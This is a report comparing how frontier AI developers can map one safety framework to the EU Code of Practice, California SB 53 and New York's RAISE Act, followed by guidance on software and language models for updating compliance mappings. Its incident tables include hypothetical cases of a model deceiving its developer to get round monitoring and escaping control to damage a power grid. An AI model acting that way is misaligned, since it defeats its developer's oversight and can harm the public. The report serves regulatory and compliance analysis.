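Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often publish a safety framework that lists the catastrophic risks they test for, the results they would treat as dangerous and the safeguards they would then add. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all rely on these frameworks, so a developer has good reason to write one text for all three. A single text works fairly well for planning and testing but badly for incidents, because the rules require reports of different events to different recipients.

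### The three sets of rules

The Code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* dates its final version to 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

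California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed those changes on 27 March 2026, bringing the law close to California's. A mapping based on the December text would now be wrong about who is covered and what the penalties are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer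 up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company whose largest model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU and none under either state law. Suppose instead that a developer with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Europe, California and New York. All three sets of rules apply, assuming the developer has signed the Code:

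| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Four named risks, plus others the provider identifies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as California |
| Assessment | Before release, after material changes, and normally every six months for the most capable models | Published summary by release; internal-use summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
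| Incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Disclosure of how the developer uses third parties | Same as California |

Small differences in wording also matter. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while New York's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten. A short statement of principles might be enough for California but not for New York, so the developer should write to the New York standard.

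### Where the strictest rule is enough

Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property and is caused by the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

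The Code sets no minimum number of victims. Every signatory must assess four risks: the same four kinds of weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Code and the state laws treat cyberattacks quite differently, even though they look alike in a table. If a criminal gang used the model to find weaknesses in hospital software but chose every target itself, the Code's cyber-offence risk would cover the model's help, but the state laws' cyberattack category would not, because people were directing the attack.

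A developer that assesses the Code's four risks will therefore cover most of the state definition. It should add autonomous theft and extortion, which don't fit neatly under any of the four, and check its thresholds against the states' figures for casualties and damage. It can then use the same risk assessment in all three places.

Timing is harder to combine. The Code calls for lighter tests throughout development, a full assessment before release and, for the provider's most capable models, an updated report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months unless an exception applies. The states also require large developers to send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model internally, normally every three months, and this duty starts before any release. A developer that used a model in its own research for six months before selling it could send each state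 two summaries before sending the AI Office its first report on that model. A quarterly schedule is frequent enough for the Code, but a summary of internal risks lacks most of what the Code's report must contain, such as evaluation results and a justification for going ahead.

The Code has the strictest rules on outside review. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires the developer to keep giving outside evaluators access after release. The state laws require the developer to describe its approach to third parties and publish how far they were involved, which could be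 not at all. Evidence gathered for the EU will satisfy the state laws on this point if the developer publishes a summary of it.

The Code can also become stricter without a new edition. Many of its measures call for evaluations or methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. A weapons test that met the standard in July 2025 may therefore fall short in December 2026. The edition column of a mapping won't show this change, so the developer also needs to record when someone last compared each test with current research.

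### Incidents that only some rules cover

A compliance team can't solve the incident problem just by adopting the shortest deadline everywhere, as the table below shows. The second case assumes that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a condition in the state laws.

| Hypothetical incident | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report required | No report required |
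| Outside any test, the model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, and no harm follows | No fixed deadline, but may require an updated model report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| One user dies after following the model's medical advice | 10 days | No report required | No report required |
| The model escapes control and irreversibly damages a power grid, and three patients die | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

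The states count theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the Code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself. Conversely, state law covers deception before anyone is harmed, while the Code's reporting deadlines depend on harms and breaches that have already occurred. The correct relation type is therefore "intersecting".

In the power-grid case, the developer could meet all three deadlines by filing within two days, or within 24 hours if more lives were in danger. It would still need to send separate reports to the AI Office (and, where applicable, national authorities) under the Code, to California's Office of Emergency Services, and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Under the Code, the first report covers the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, among other things. The states'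 forms also include the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, neither of which is on the Code's list.

Summaries of the Code can obscure its reporting steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the Code as requiring a report within 2 to 15 days that includes a root cause analysis, but under the Code that analysis is not part of the first report. A developer that relied on the summary might miss a two-day deadline because it was still investigating the cause. Latham & Watkins also says the Code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, so a developer should record its reasons whenever it decides not to report.

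### When a published promise becomes a duty

Under the state laws, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and New York's attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

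Using one framework for several laws can turn a voluntary EU commitment into an American legal duty. Suppose the developer copies the Code's rule on outside evaluators into its public framework as "independent experts will test every new model". It later searches for an expert on harmful manipulation, finds nobody qualified and releases the model with a wider safety margin. The Code allows this, but the published sentence makes no exception, so the developer may have broken its own framework and therefore state law. The developer should have copied the Code's exception along with the rule.

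The same rule gives lawyers a reason to weaken the text. A developer could hardly violate a sentence like "We may consider outside testing where appropriate", but readers learn almost nothing from it. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording in most of the frameworks they examined, often for important actions such as pausing development.

Some developers may prefer to put ambitious goals in one document and enforceable promises in another, though staff then have to keep the two consistent. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 while keeping its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues judged the more comprehensive. Even a single framework normally needs two copies, because the AI Office receives it unredacted while the public version may omit trade secrets and security details. Updates are easier to combine, because the Code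 requires a dated changelog explaining what changed and why, and the same explanation can serve as the justification the states require within 30 days of a material change.

### What comparisons of company frameworks measure

In April 2025, while the Code was still a draft, Stelling and a different group of colleagues published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure in the safety section of the third draft, they looked for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and reports on individual models. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures. They did not present these passages as evidence of legal compliance. The paper was useful in the debate over the draft because it showed that many of the proposed measures had some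 precedent in the industry.

Developers' links to the draft code need checking before anyone reuses them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. Commitment 14 therefore no longer exists, and a row that cites Commitment 8 may now refer to a different subject. Outside evaluation is easy to miss when converting the links, because none of the ten commitments is devoted to it and the duty is instead in Measure 3.5 and an appendix.

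The later study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks instead of just matching passages. The researchers took 65 criteria from a risk management model based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with lower marks for vague promises, and weighted the results. Two further researchers reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54%.

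These scores don't measure compliance with any of the three sets of rules. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic, for example, has since released a new version of its policy, in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for each score.

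The more important limitation is that the researchers scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. They give the example of a company that earns a good score for defining danger thresholds but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company can also fail to do what it wrote. The researchers report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with strong internal safeguards can score poorly if it publishes little about them.

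A control mapping can be complete even when a test it relies on misses a dangerous capability. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework says that it tests every model for weapons knowledge and adds safeguards if the model answers at least 95 of 100 expert questions correctly. This sentence matches passages in the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One model answers 91 correctly, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. But the model had refused to answer six of the questions counted as wrong. After outsiders train it not to refuse, it answers 97 correctly, which is above the framework's threshold.

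The Code addresses this problem in its appendix on evaluations, which requires developers to match the efforts a realistic attacker would make to draw out a model's abilities. The state laws don't require this, so a developer that designed its test around them could follow its framework exactly and never find the error. The mapping should therefore link to the evaluation itself, with the version tested, the methods used to overcome refusals and the reasons for the threshold.

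### The White House accord

Federal commitments are newer and less specific. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the announcement the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

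Dates followed in December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that board reviews also have a January date.

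The auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to examine. During January they could check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its controls meet the accord's minimum. A developer can already map the commitment to hire an auditor and attach the contract as evidence, but for now it should enter only the due date for the control standards. If it fills that row with controls from SB 53, it will have to remember in February that it chose them before seeing the standards.

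Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord's promise of independent assessments and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one. The Code defines an independent evaluator as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditor who depended on one AI company for most of its income might satisfy the accord but not this definition. The Code also requires evaluators to test the model, whereas an auditor of internal controls could confirm that the developer's safety team approved a release without testing the model. The developer should check what the auditor will do before entering one contract as evidence for both rows.

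### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) writes for the organisation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to release key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

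Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 withheld records. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The government cited three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which cover classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal material.

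An outsider can put that title and date in a mapping but nothing else of use. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models are "covered", when a developer must offer one for testing or what it has to hand over. The right entry for the relation type is "not assessed, text withheld", because "unrelated" would be a guess, and so would "intersecting", even though the subject sounds close to the Code's evaluations. Outsiders also can't track version changes, because the administration could replace the document without their knowing that an older edition had existed.

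*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that keeping the review framework secret favours the large companies that have read it, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A smaller developer cannot prepare for rules it has never seen. Even a company that has the text may be unable to show it to an auditor, who would then have to take the company's mapping on trust.

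Some of this is worth keeping secret, because detailed test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Publishing definitions, deadlines and the list of information a company must supply carries much less risk. California and New York already make their requirements public and keep incident reports confidential, and the federal government could do the same.

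### Recognising another jurisdiction's rules

Mutual recognition would let a developer satisfy one authority by complying with another's rules. The argument for it is strongest during an emergency. In the power-grid failure described above, the developer's engineers would be trying to regain control of the model while its lawyers prepared reports for offices in Brussels, Sacramento and New York. If all three accepted the same report, people who understand the model could spend more time on the failure.

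Both states' laws already include a limited, one-way version of this. A state office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal rules, the state treats it as compliant to the extent that it does. Breaking the federal rules then violates state law, and the office must withdraw the designation if the rules stop being equivalent. New York also requires developers to send it copies of their reports at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities. The clauses cover only federal rules, so complying with the EU Code cannot replace a state report. A state also could not sensibly designate the unpublished testing framework, because developers and the public cannot check the text that the state would have to find equivalent.

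Critics of recognition worry that companies will follow the weakest version that any authority accepts. The incident table gives some support to this worry. If the EU accepted California's reports in place of its own, it would no longer be told about stolen weights and single deaths. If California accepted the EU's reports, it could miss a model that deceived its developer without yet causing harm. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar danger within the industry, where several companies judge risk relative to their competitors and could lower their standards together.

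The states' clauses guard against this by requiring equivalence and ending recognition when equivalence ends. A good agreement with the EU would need the same protection for each requirement. Authorities could begin with a common form containing every field that any of them needs, while each kept its own deadlines and list of reportable incidents. The developer would write each report once, and no authority would lose information it now receives.

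Using one framework for several laws may become harder before it becomes easier. New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements, which could make the state's rules differ more from California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. A developer that finishes its mapping in December 2026 should plan to review it in February 2027, after New York's law has taken effect and the White House's control standards are due.

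## Updating mappings with shared catalogues, software and language models

A company can follow seven steps to update a mapping after a rule changes. Software can do much of the comparing and flagging, and a shared library reduces the number of tables to edit. Neither can do the hardest step, which is judging whether a control still does what the new text requires.

### Seven steps and one changed article

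The software company from the earlier examples gives its engineers a yearly AI course that ends with a test. Its library links the course to Article 4 of the EU AI Act on AI literacy, clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 on competence and NIST's Govern 2.2 on training. In July 2026 the EU reworded Article 4, so companies must now support literacy instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it. The update could go like this:

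1. **Fix the edition of each source.** The Article 4 row cites the Act as published on 12 July 2024, and the company has kept a copy of that text. Official websites often replace old wording, so without the copy staff might have nothing to compare.
2. **Watch official channels.** One named employee checks the EU's Official Journal, NIST's publication pages and the ISO and CEN catalogues every week. Law firms' newsletters are useful prompts, but nobody changes a row before reading the official text.
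3. **Compare the texts.** The employee finds that the duty to "ensure" literacy has gone. They also check the rest of the amendment for new articles and dates, which can affect a row even if its own article is the same.
4. **Flag the affected links.** The link to Article 4 gets the status "under review". The links to clause 7.2 and Govern 2.2 stay as they are, because those documents have not changed.
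5. **Judge each relation again.** The old label was "subset", because a course cannot by itself ensure that everyone knows enough. That reason no longer applies. But the course is only for engineers, and six support staff also operate the model, so the label is still "subset" for a different reason.
6. **Retest the evidence.** The training log shows that 40 engineers took the course and 37 passed. Attendance is now good evidence for Article 4. The test scores still help to show competence under clause 7.2, so the company keeps the test and follows up the three failures.
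7. **Record who decided and when.** The head of training signs a new line in the two-date record, gives the reason and sets a deadline for training the support staff.

The review found six people without training and kept the company from dropping a test that another requirement still needed. The relation label was the same before and after, so comparing only the labels would have shown no change.

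### Direct tables or a central library

The work in steps 4 and 5 depends on how many tables cite the changed requirement. A company can map each document directly to every other, or map each one to a central library, often called a hub. With *n* documents, direct mapping takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, and a hub takes *n*.

| Documents | Direct tables | Tables with a hub | Direct tables to check after one revision | Hub tables to check after one revision |
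|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

A company that follows only the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 therefore needs as many tables with a hub as without one, although the hub still makes updates easier. A hub saves many tables once the company adds bank rules, state laws and security standards. If a changed article appeared in three rows of each table that covers it, a company with eight documents would check 21 rows with direct mappings and three with a hub.

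Rewording one of the hub's controls can affect the links to all eight documents, so the company should change its own controls less often than outside bodies change theirs. The eight hub tables also imply relationships between 28 pairs of documents that nobody has compared directly. Links inferred through a shared control can fail, as the NIST and ISO/IEC examples showed. If the company relied on all 28, it would have to review them all and would lose most of the saving.

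The company can avoid most of this by using the hub for daily work and keeping a direct table for any pair it will cite to an outsider. For EN 18286 and Article 17 of the AI Act, that table already exists as an annex to the standard.

Advocates of hubs sometimes overstate the saving. The number of mappings grows quadratically when a company maps every document to every other. DZone, a site for software developers, says that overhead also grows quadratically for companies that run a separate programme for each framework. Separate programmes may be wasteful, but these companies are not mapping the frameworks to each other, so eight frameworks require only eight programmes.

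### NIST's reference programme

NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy mappings, the National Online Informative References Program, is a public version of the hub design. Every mapping links a NIST publication, which Keller and colleagues call the focal document, to another document. The catalogue therefore cannot hold a direct mapping between two non-NIST documents, such as the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Users could only infer one through a NIST publication mapped to both.

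The programme keeps mappings separate from the documents they cover, so a developer can correct a mapping without waiting for NIST to reissue a publication. Each mapping has its own version number, starting at 1.0.0. Its entry records its status, from work-in-progress draft to final, and whether it covers every element of the outside document. The coverage field would have helped explain the missing clause in Microsoft's crosswalk.

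Drafts stay open for public comment for 30 days. When the final version is ready, NIST removes the draft from the catalogue, so a company that relied on a draft should save its own copy. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, lets NIST detect any change made since it checked the file, but doesn't verify that the links in the file are right.

Descriptions of the programme can go out of date too. P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing risks in software supply chains, announced in February that the programme had accepted its mapping to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The announcement gives version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework as an example of NIST's documents, although version 2.0 had come out two years earlier. The mapping is unaffected because it covers a different document, but a reader could copy the wrong version into a library.

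### A file format for mappings

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's format for writing controls in files that software can read. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* explains how the format represents mappings. Each mapping file identifies the two documents, lists the links and their relation types, and records how the mapper made them, whether the work is complete and how confident the mapper is. The file refers to controls by identifier without repeating their text, which is convenient for standards that are sold, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

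The mapping format is fairly new. A copy of the release files on SourceForge (2025) shows that NIST added it in OSCAL version 1.2.0, with files dated 12 December 2025. DZone dates it to version 1.2.1 in March 2026, but NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference* confirms the earlier version. The format has since reached at least version 1.2.3, according to NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference*. A company should record the OSCAL version in its mapping files because the format can change.

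Slides from a July 2025 workshop by the OSCAL Foundation (2025) suggest that a company write its own control framework in OSCAL and map it to outside frameworks, which would give it a machine-readable common control library. Both frameworks in a mapping must be available as an OSCAL catalogue or a selection from one, so someone would first have to encode the articles of the AI Act.

An example in NIST's documentation shows why the method behind a label matters. Control A reads "Implement TLS", the protocol that encrypts web traffic, while Control B requires TLS version 1.2 or above.

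- By wording, A is a subset of B, because B contains everything in A plus a minimum version.
- By function, A is a superset of B, because four versions of TLS satisfy A and only two satisfy B.

Both labels are correct, and a company using TLS 1.0 meets A but fails B whichever one the file contains. But "superset" can mean that a control requires more or that it allows more, and earlier tables in the bias-test example used it in the first sense. Someone who saw only "superset" could therefore think that A covers everything in B and accept TLS 1.0 as sufficient. A plain sentence in the notes, such as "any company that meets B also meets A, but a company can meet A without meeting B", makes the relationship clear.

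NIST recommends comparison by wording as the method that best supports automation, but a company usually needs a comparison by function, because an auditor will ask what its systems do. NIST also says that an accurate mapping can reduce the cost of an assessment by letting assessors infer results for one document from evidence gathered for another. In the TLS example, assessors can infer results for A from evidence gathered for B, but the reverse inference would pass a company with outdated encryption.

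### Two designs for a stable library

Dhiman proposes a five-layer library that should survive changes in the law without a redesign. For the bias test, the principle of protection from discrimination leads to the company's fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, the legal duty in Article 10, and finally the test report. An engineer can read down the layers to decide what to build, and an auditor can read up from the report to the principle.

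Across these layers, Dhiman sets eight subject areas, or domains, that are meant to stay the same when articles and deadlines change. The links are in a public, machine-readable file under version control, so staff can compare any two versions to see which links changed, though they still need a written reason for each change.

The July 2026 amendment is a fair test of the design. Postponing the high-risk duties changes only a date in the legal layer. Moving the permission to use sensitive data from Article 10 to Article 4a takes more work, because Dhiman's table lists only Article 10 under data governance and somebody has to add the new article. The domain stays the same in both cases. But a heading as broad as "data governance" would remain usable after almost any amendment, so the company avoids reorganising the library but still has to check the links inside it. Dhiman accepts that the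 links will need periodic remapping.

*UGAF-ITS*, the governance framework for transport systems, also has eight stable domains, but they differ from Dhiman's. It separates documentation from transparency, which Dhiman combines, and has no domain for accountability. Both label their domains D1 to D8, but D3 is data governance in Dhiman's library and human oversight in *UGAF-ITS*. A company that merged the two files by domain number would put its data checks under human oversight.

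The transport framework reduces 154 requirements from the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to 12 controls. Its researchers apply three tests to each pair of requirements. The two TLS controls would go through them like this:

- **Intent:** do both require the same action on the same thing? Yes, both require encryption of web traffic.
- **Evidence:** would one record satisfy an assessor of either? Yes, a configuration report that names the TLS version.
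- **Strictness:** does everything that meets one also meet the other? Only from B to A, so B becomes the library's control and A stays linked to it.

If neither requirement is stricter, the library combines them. For example, the AI Act specifies how people can intervene and ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented management, so the human oversight controls include both.

These tests are more useful for step 5 than a choice between five labels, because colleagues who disagree can find the question they differ on. However, a company that builds its library by taking the stricter rule may apply EU requirements to a minor tool that it never sells in Europe. Each control's record should therefore also include the source of its strictest part, so that staff can drop that part when the law does not apply.

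*UGAF-ITS* reports that its library covers 91.9% of the AI Act requirements and 88.7% of the NIST subcategories for a full transport system. These percentages leave out eight of about 45 AI Act requirements and ten of NIST's 72 subcategories, which the researchers excluded beforehand. Counting these, coverage falls to about 76% for each (34 of 45 and 55 of 72). The exclusions are reasonable for engineers, since they include duties of outside assessment bodies. But the excluded NIST items come from groups including Govern 1, which covers AI inventories and decommissioning, so a company would need to address those elsewhere.

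The study also replaces a list of 37 separate compliance documents with 20 shared ones, a reduction of 46%. The researchers wrote the list of 37 themselves. If they had listed 33 documents, the reduction would be 39%, and if they had listed 41, it would be 51%. The number of documents is also a poor guide to the hours needed to write them, because one risk file for three audiences may take longer than a file for one.

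A software check found no broken links in the library, but it only follows links inside the library and cannot establish that a cited passage exists or fits the mapping. The paper cites "Annex A.15" of ISO/IEC 42001 on human oversight, although the groups in that annex end at A.10. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, with a footnote on the proposed delay, so its dates need updating too.

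The researchers tried the library with 8, 12 and 36 controls. With 36, no single control drew on all three sources, which defeats the purpose of a shared library. Their structural measures were nearly the same for 8 and 12, and they chose 12 because it separates activities that happen at different times, such as assessing a risk and treating it. A company will also have to choose how many controls to use, based on who does the work.

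Nobody has yet shown that either design reduces work in practice. Dhiman's is conceptual, and *UGAF-ITS* used four invented transport systems. It did not measure how much effort an update takes or test whether independent experts would produce the same links. A planned study would compare how two practitioners classify 30 requirements using the published instructions. That would be a good start, but timing a real update, such as the July amendment, would give companies a better idea of the work involved.

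### What software can check

Software is most dependable when the evidence is a number. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 26 requirements drawn from security and privacy rules, with conditions for testing evidence against them. One rule requires a company to encrypt at least 95% of its data. When a simulated energy company had encrypted only 85%, the program marked it as partly compliant and flagged the figure that fell short.

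The program gave the expected answer in all 11 simulated cases, but the same researchers had written the rules, the evidence and the answers. When they tried to fool it, they found that it accepts evidence a company merely declares. If someone typed "95%" without encrypting anything, the program would pass it. Software can therefore repeat step 6 every night, but a person still has to check occasionally that the number comes from the system.

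Finding links between texts is harder, because documents use different words for the same thing and the same word for different things. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tested a simple program that links requirements with shared keywords. It scored about 0.30 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds.

Suppose a program proposes 60 links for the software company's library, of which 45 are right, and misses another 15. Precision and recall are both 75%, so F1 is 0.75. An expert who reviews the proposals can remove the 15 wrong ones, but to find the 15 missing links, the company would have to search the unlinked requirements separately, a step that most advice about reviewing AI output leaves out.

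The experts' own links are also an imperfect standard. *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of security objectives for software, tested its hand-made mappings against links that NIST publishes. Where NIST had linked two items, the researchers had given both the same main objective in 42.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% when they shuffled the pairs. When they included secondary objectives, at least one matched in 70.3% of cases, compared with 21.2% for shuffled pairs. The mappings therefore contain information, but two careful human efforts still differed on the main objective more than half the time.

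The same project's earlier papers reported agreement of 100% and 97.46% for links based on similar wording. *AppSec Core* corrects those figures and finds that such links agree with outside references far less well than the hand-made ones. High scores can therefore mislead, and a company that sees a vendor claim 97% accuracy should ask what counted as a match.

### How accurate language models are

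A language model can recognise that "workforce training" and "staff competence" are related even though they share no keyword, so it should do better than the keyword program. The published tests support using models to suggest links, but they do not yet show how often the suggestions are right.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) reports the closest test. At the Japan AI Safety Institute, the researchers had five models compare ten policy documents on 15 themes, such as data quality and incident reporting, and score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. Three experts who scored two of the pairs largely agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. That is a large error on a scale where 1 means slight overlap, 3 partial overlap and 5 nearly identical.

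The true error could be larger. Another model had already extracted the relevant passages and sorted them by theme, so the test did not include mistakes at that stage. The experts also worked from the extracted passages and the AI-written summaries, so they could have missed anything the models had left out. However, the five models were open-weight systems from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. The test also compared broad themes, whereas a mapping must state how one control relates to one clause. That may be easier because the texts are short, or harder because small differences in wording matter.

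*RegDivergence-101* (2026) is a similar test for legal texts, with 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions. A model had to decide whether the rules in each pair agreed or diverged, or whether one side was silent. For agreement and divergence, it scored between 0.745 and 0.966 out of 1, depending on the answer and the set of pairs. This is encouraging for step 5, but the researchers had already matched the pairs, and finding the right passages to compare is a large part of the work. They name that as the next problem to solve.

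*ReCon* (2026) compares eight open-weight models with a consensus of human experts on a different task: finding gaps between a company's policies and ISO 27002, a standard for security controls. A policy can match the standard even if nobody follows it, so step 6 would still be necessary even if a model did well on this task.

None of these studies measures how accurately a current model links individual controls in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company can run a small test of its own. It can take 50 pairs that its experts have already judged, including some with no relationship, hide the labels and ask the model for them. Staff should count at least four kinds of error separately:

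- links to passages that don't exist
- links to a neighbouring control instead of the right one
- missed links
- right links with the wrong relation type

The second kind is easy to excuse. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their framework's own links with NIST's references. Four matched exactly, and the researchers did not count the other three as errors because those links led to controls in the same family. That may be fair for a search, but the difference can matter a great deal for compliance. AI inventories and decommissioning are next to each other in NIST's framework, for example, and a company can do one without the other. With only seven links, changing one judgement would also move the result by 14 percentage points.

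### Letting a model propose and a person decide

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues let a language model propose links between requirements but not approve them. A second, rule-based program accepts a link only if both requirements exist, the relation type is on the permitted list and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. Otherwise, it flags the link as probably invented.

The first two checks take little effort, and every company should use them. The third works only where official references exist, so automatic checking is weakest just after a law changes, when the company most needs help. On the day the EU published its July amendment, for example, no official table linked the new Article 4a to anything, so the program would have flagged every proposal about it, whether or not it was correct.

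Another approach is to look for agreement between methods. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) maps a catalogue of cyberattack techniques to tasks that protect software supply chains. It finds links in two ways, by following chains of existing links through NIST publications and by separately asking a language model. One chain connects the theft of unprotected passwords to automated security scanning in three steps. A link found by both methods is better supported than a link found by only one, because chains fail when a shared control is too broad and models fail for other reasons. Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same published crosswalk.

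NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) offers practical advice. It covers the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), not the AI framework, but most of the advice applies to both. MeriTalk dates the draft to 19 August 2026, and Vance's *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (2026) reports that NIST accepted comments until 15 October.

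The guide tells users to confirm that each source is the newest version and to keep identifiers, context and status with every AI-assisted link. Users should label these links "proposed" or "derived" until an expert validates them. The sample prompts instruct the model to state plainly when the sources do not cover something. One prompt also requests a list of places where the answer relies on a documented process rather than observed practice, which is a good way to separate a written policy from evidence that people follow it.

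NIST suggests that AI could cut the time needed to draft a cybersecurity profile from weeks to hours, but it gives no measurement to support this. NIST used generative AI to make the practice files, which are for a fictional bank, so they are probably tidier than a real company's records. Any estimate of the time saved should also count the time experts need to check the draft. If a model saves three weeks of drafting and adds one week of checking, the company still gains two weeks, provided it does the checking.

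The software company could reasonably let a model compare the old and new texts in step 3, list the affected links in step 4 and suggest a relation with a reason in step 5. Staff can check each suggestion against two short passages. A named person should approve the relation, because the company will have to defend it to an auditor with reasons the auditor can examine, not just by saying that a model proposed it.

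### A database with three coverage figures

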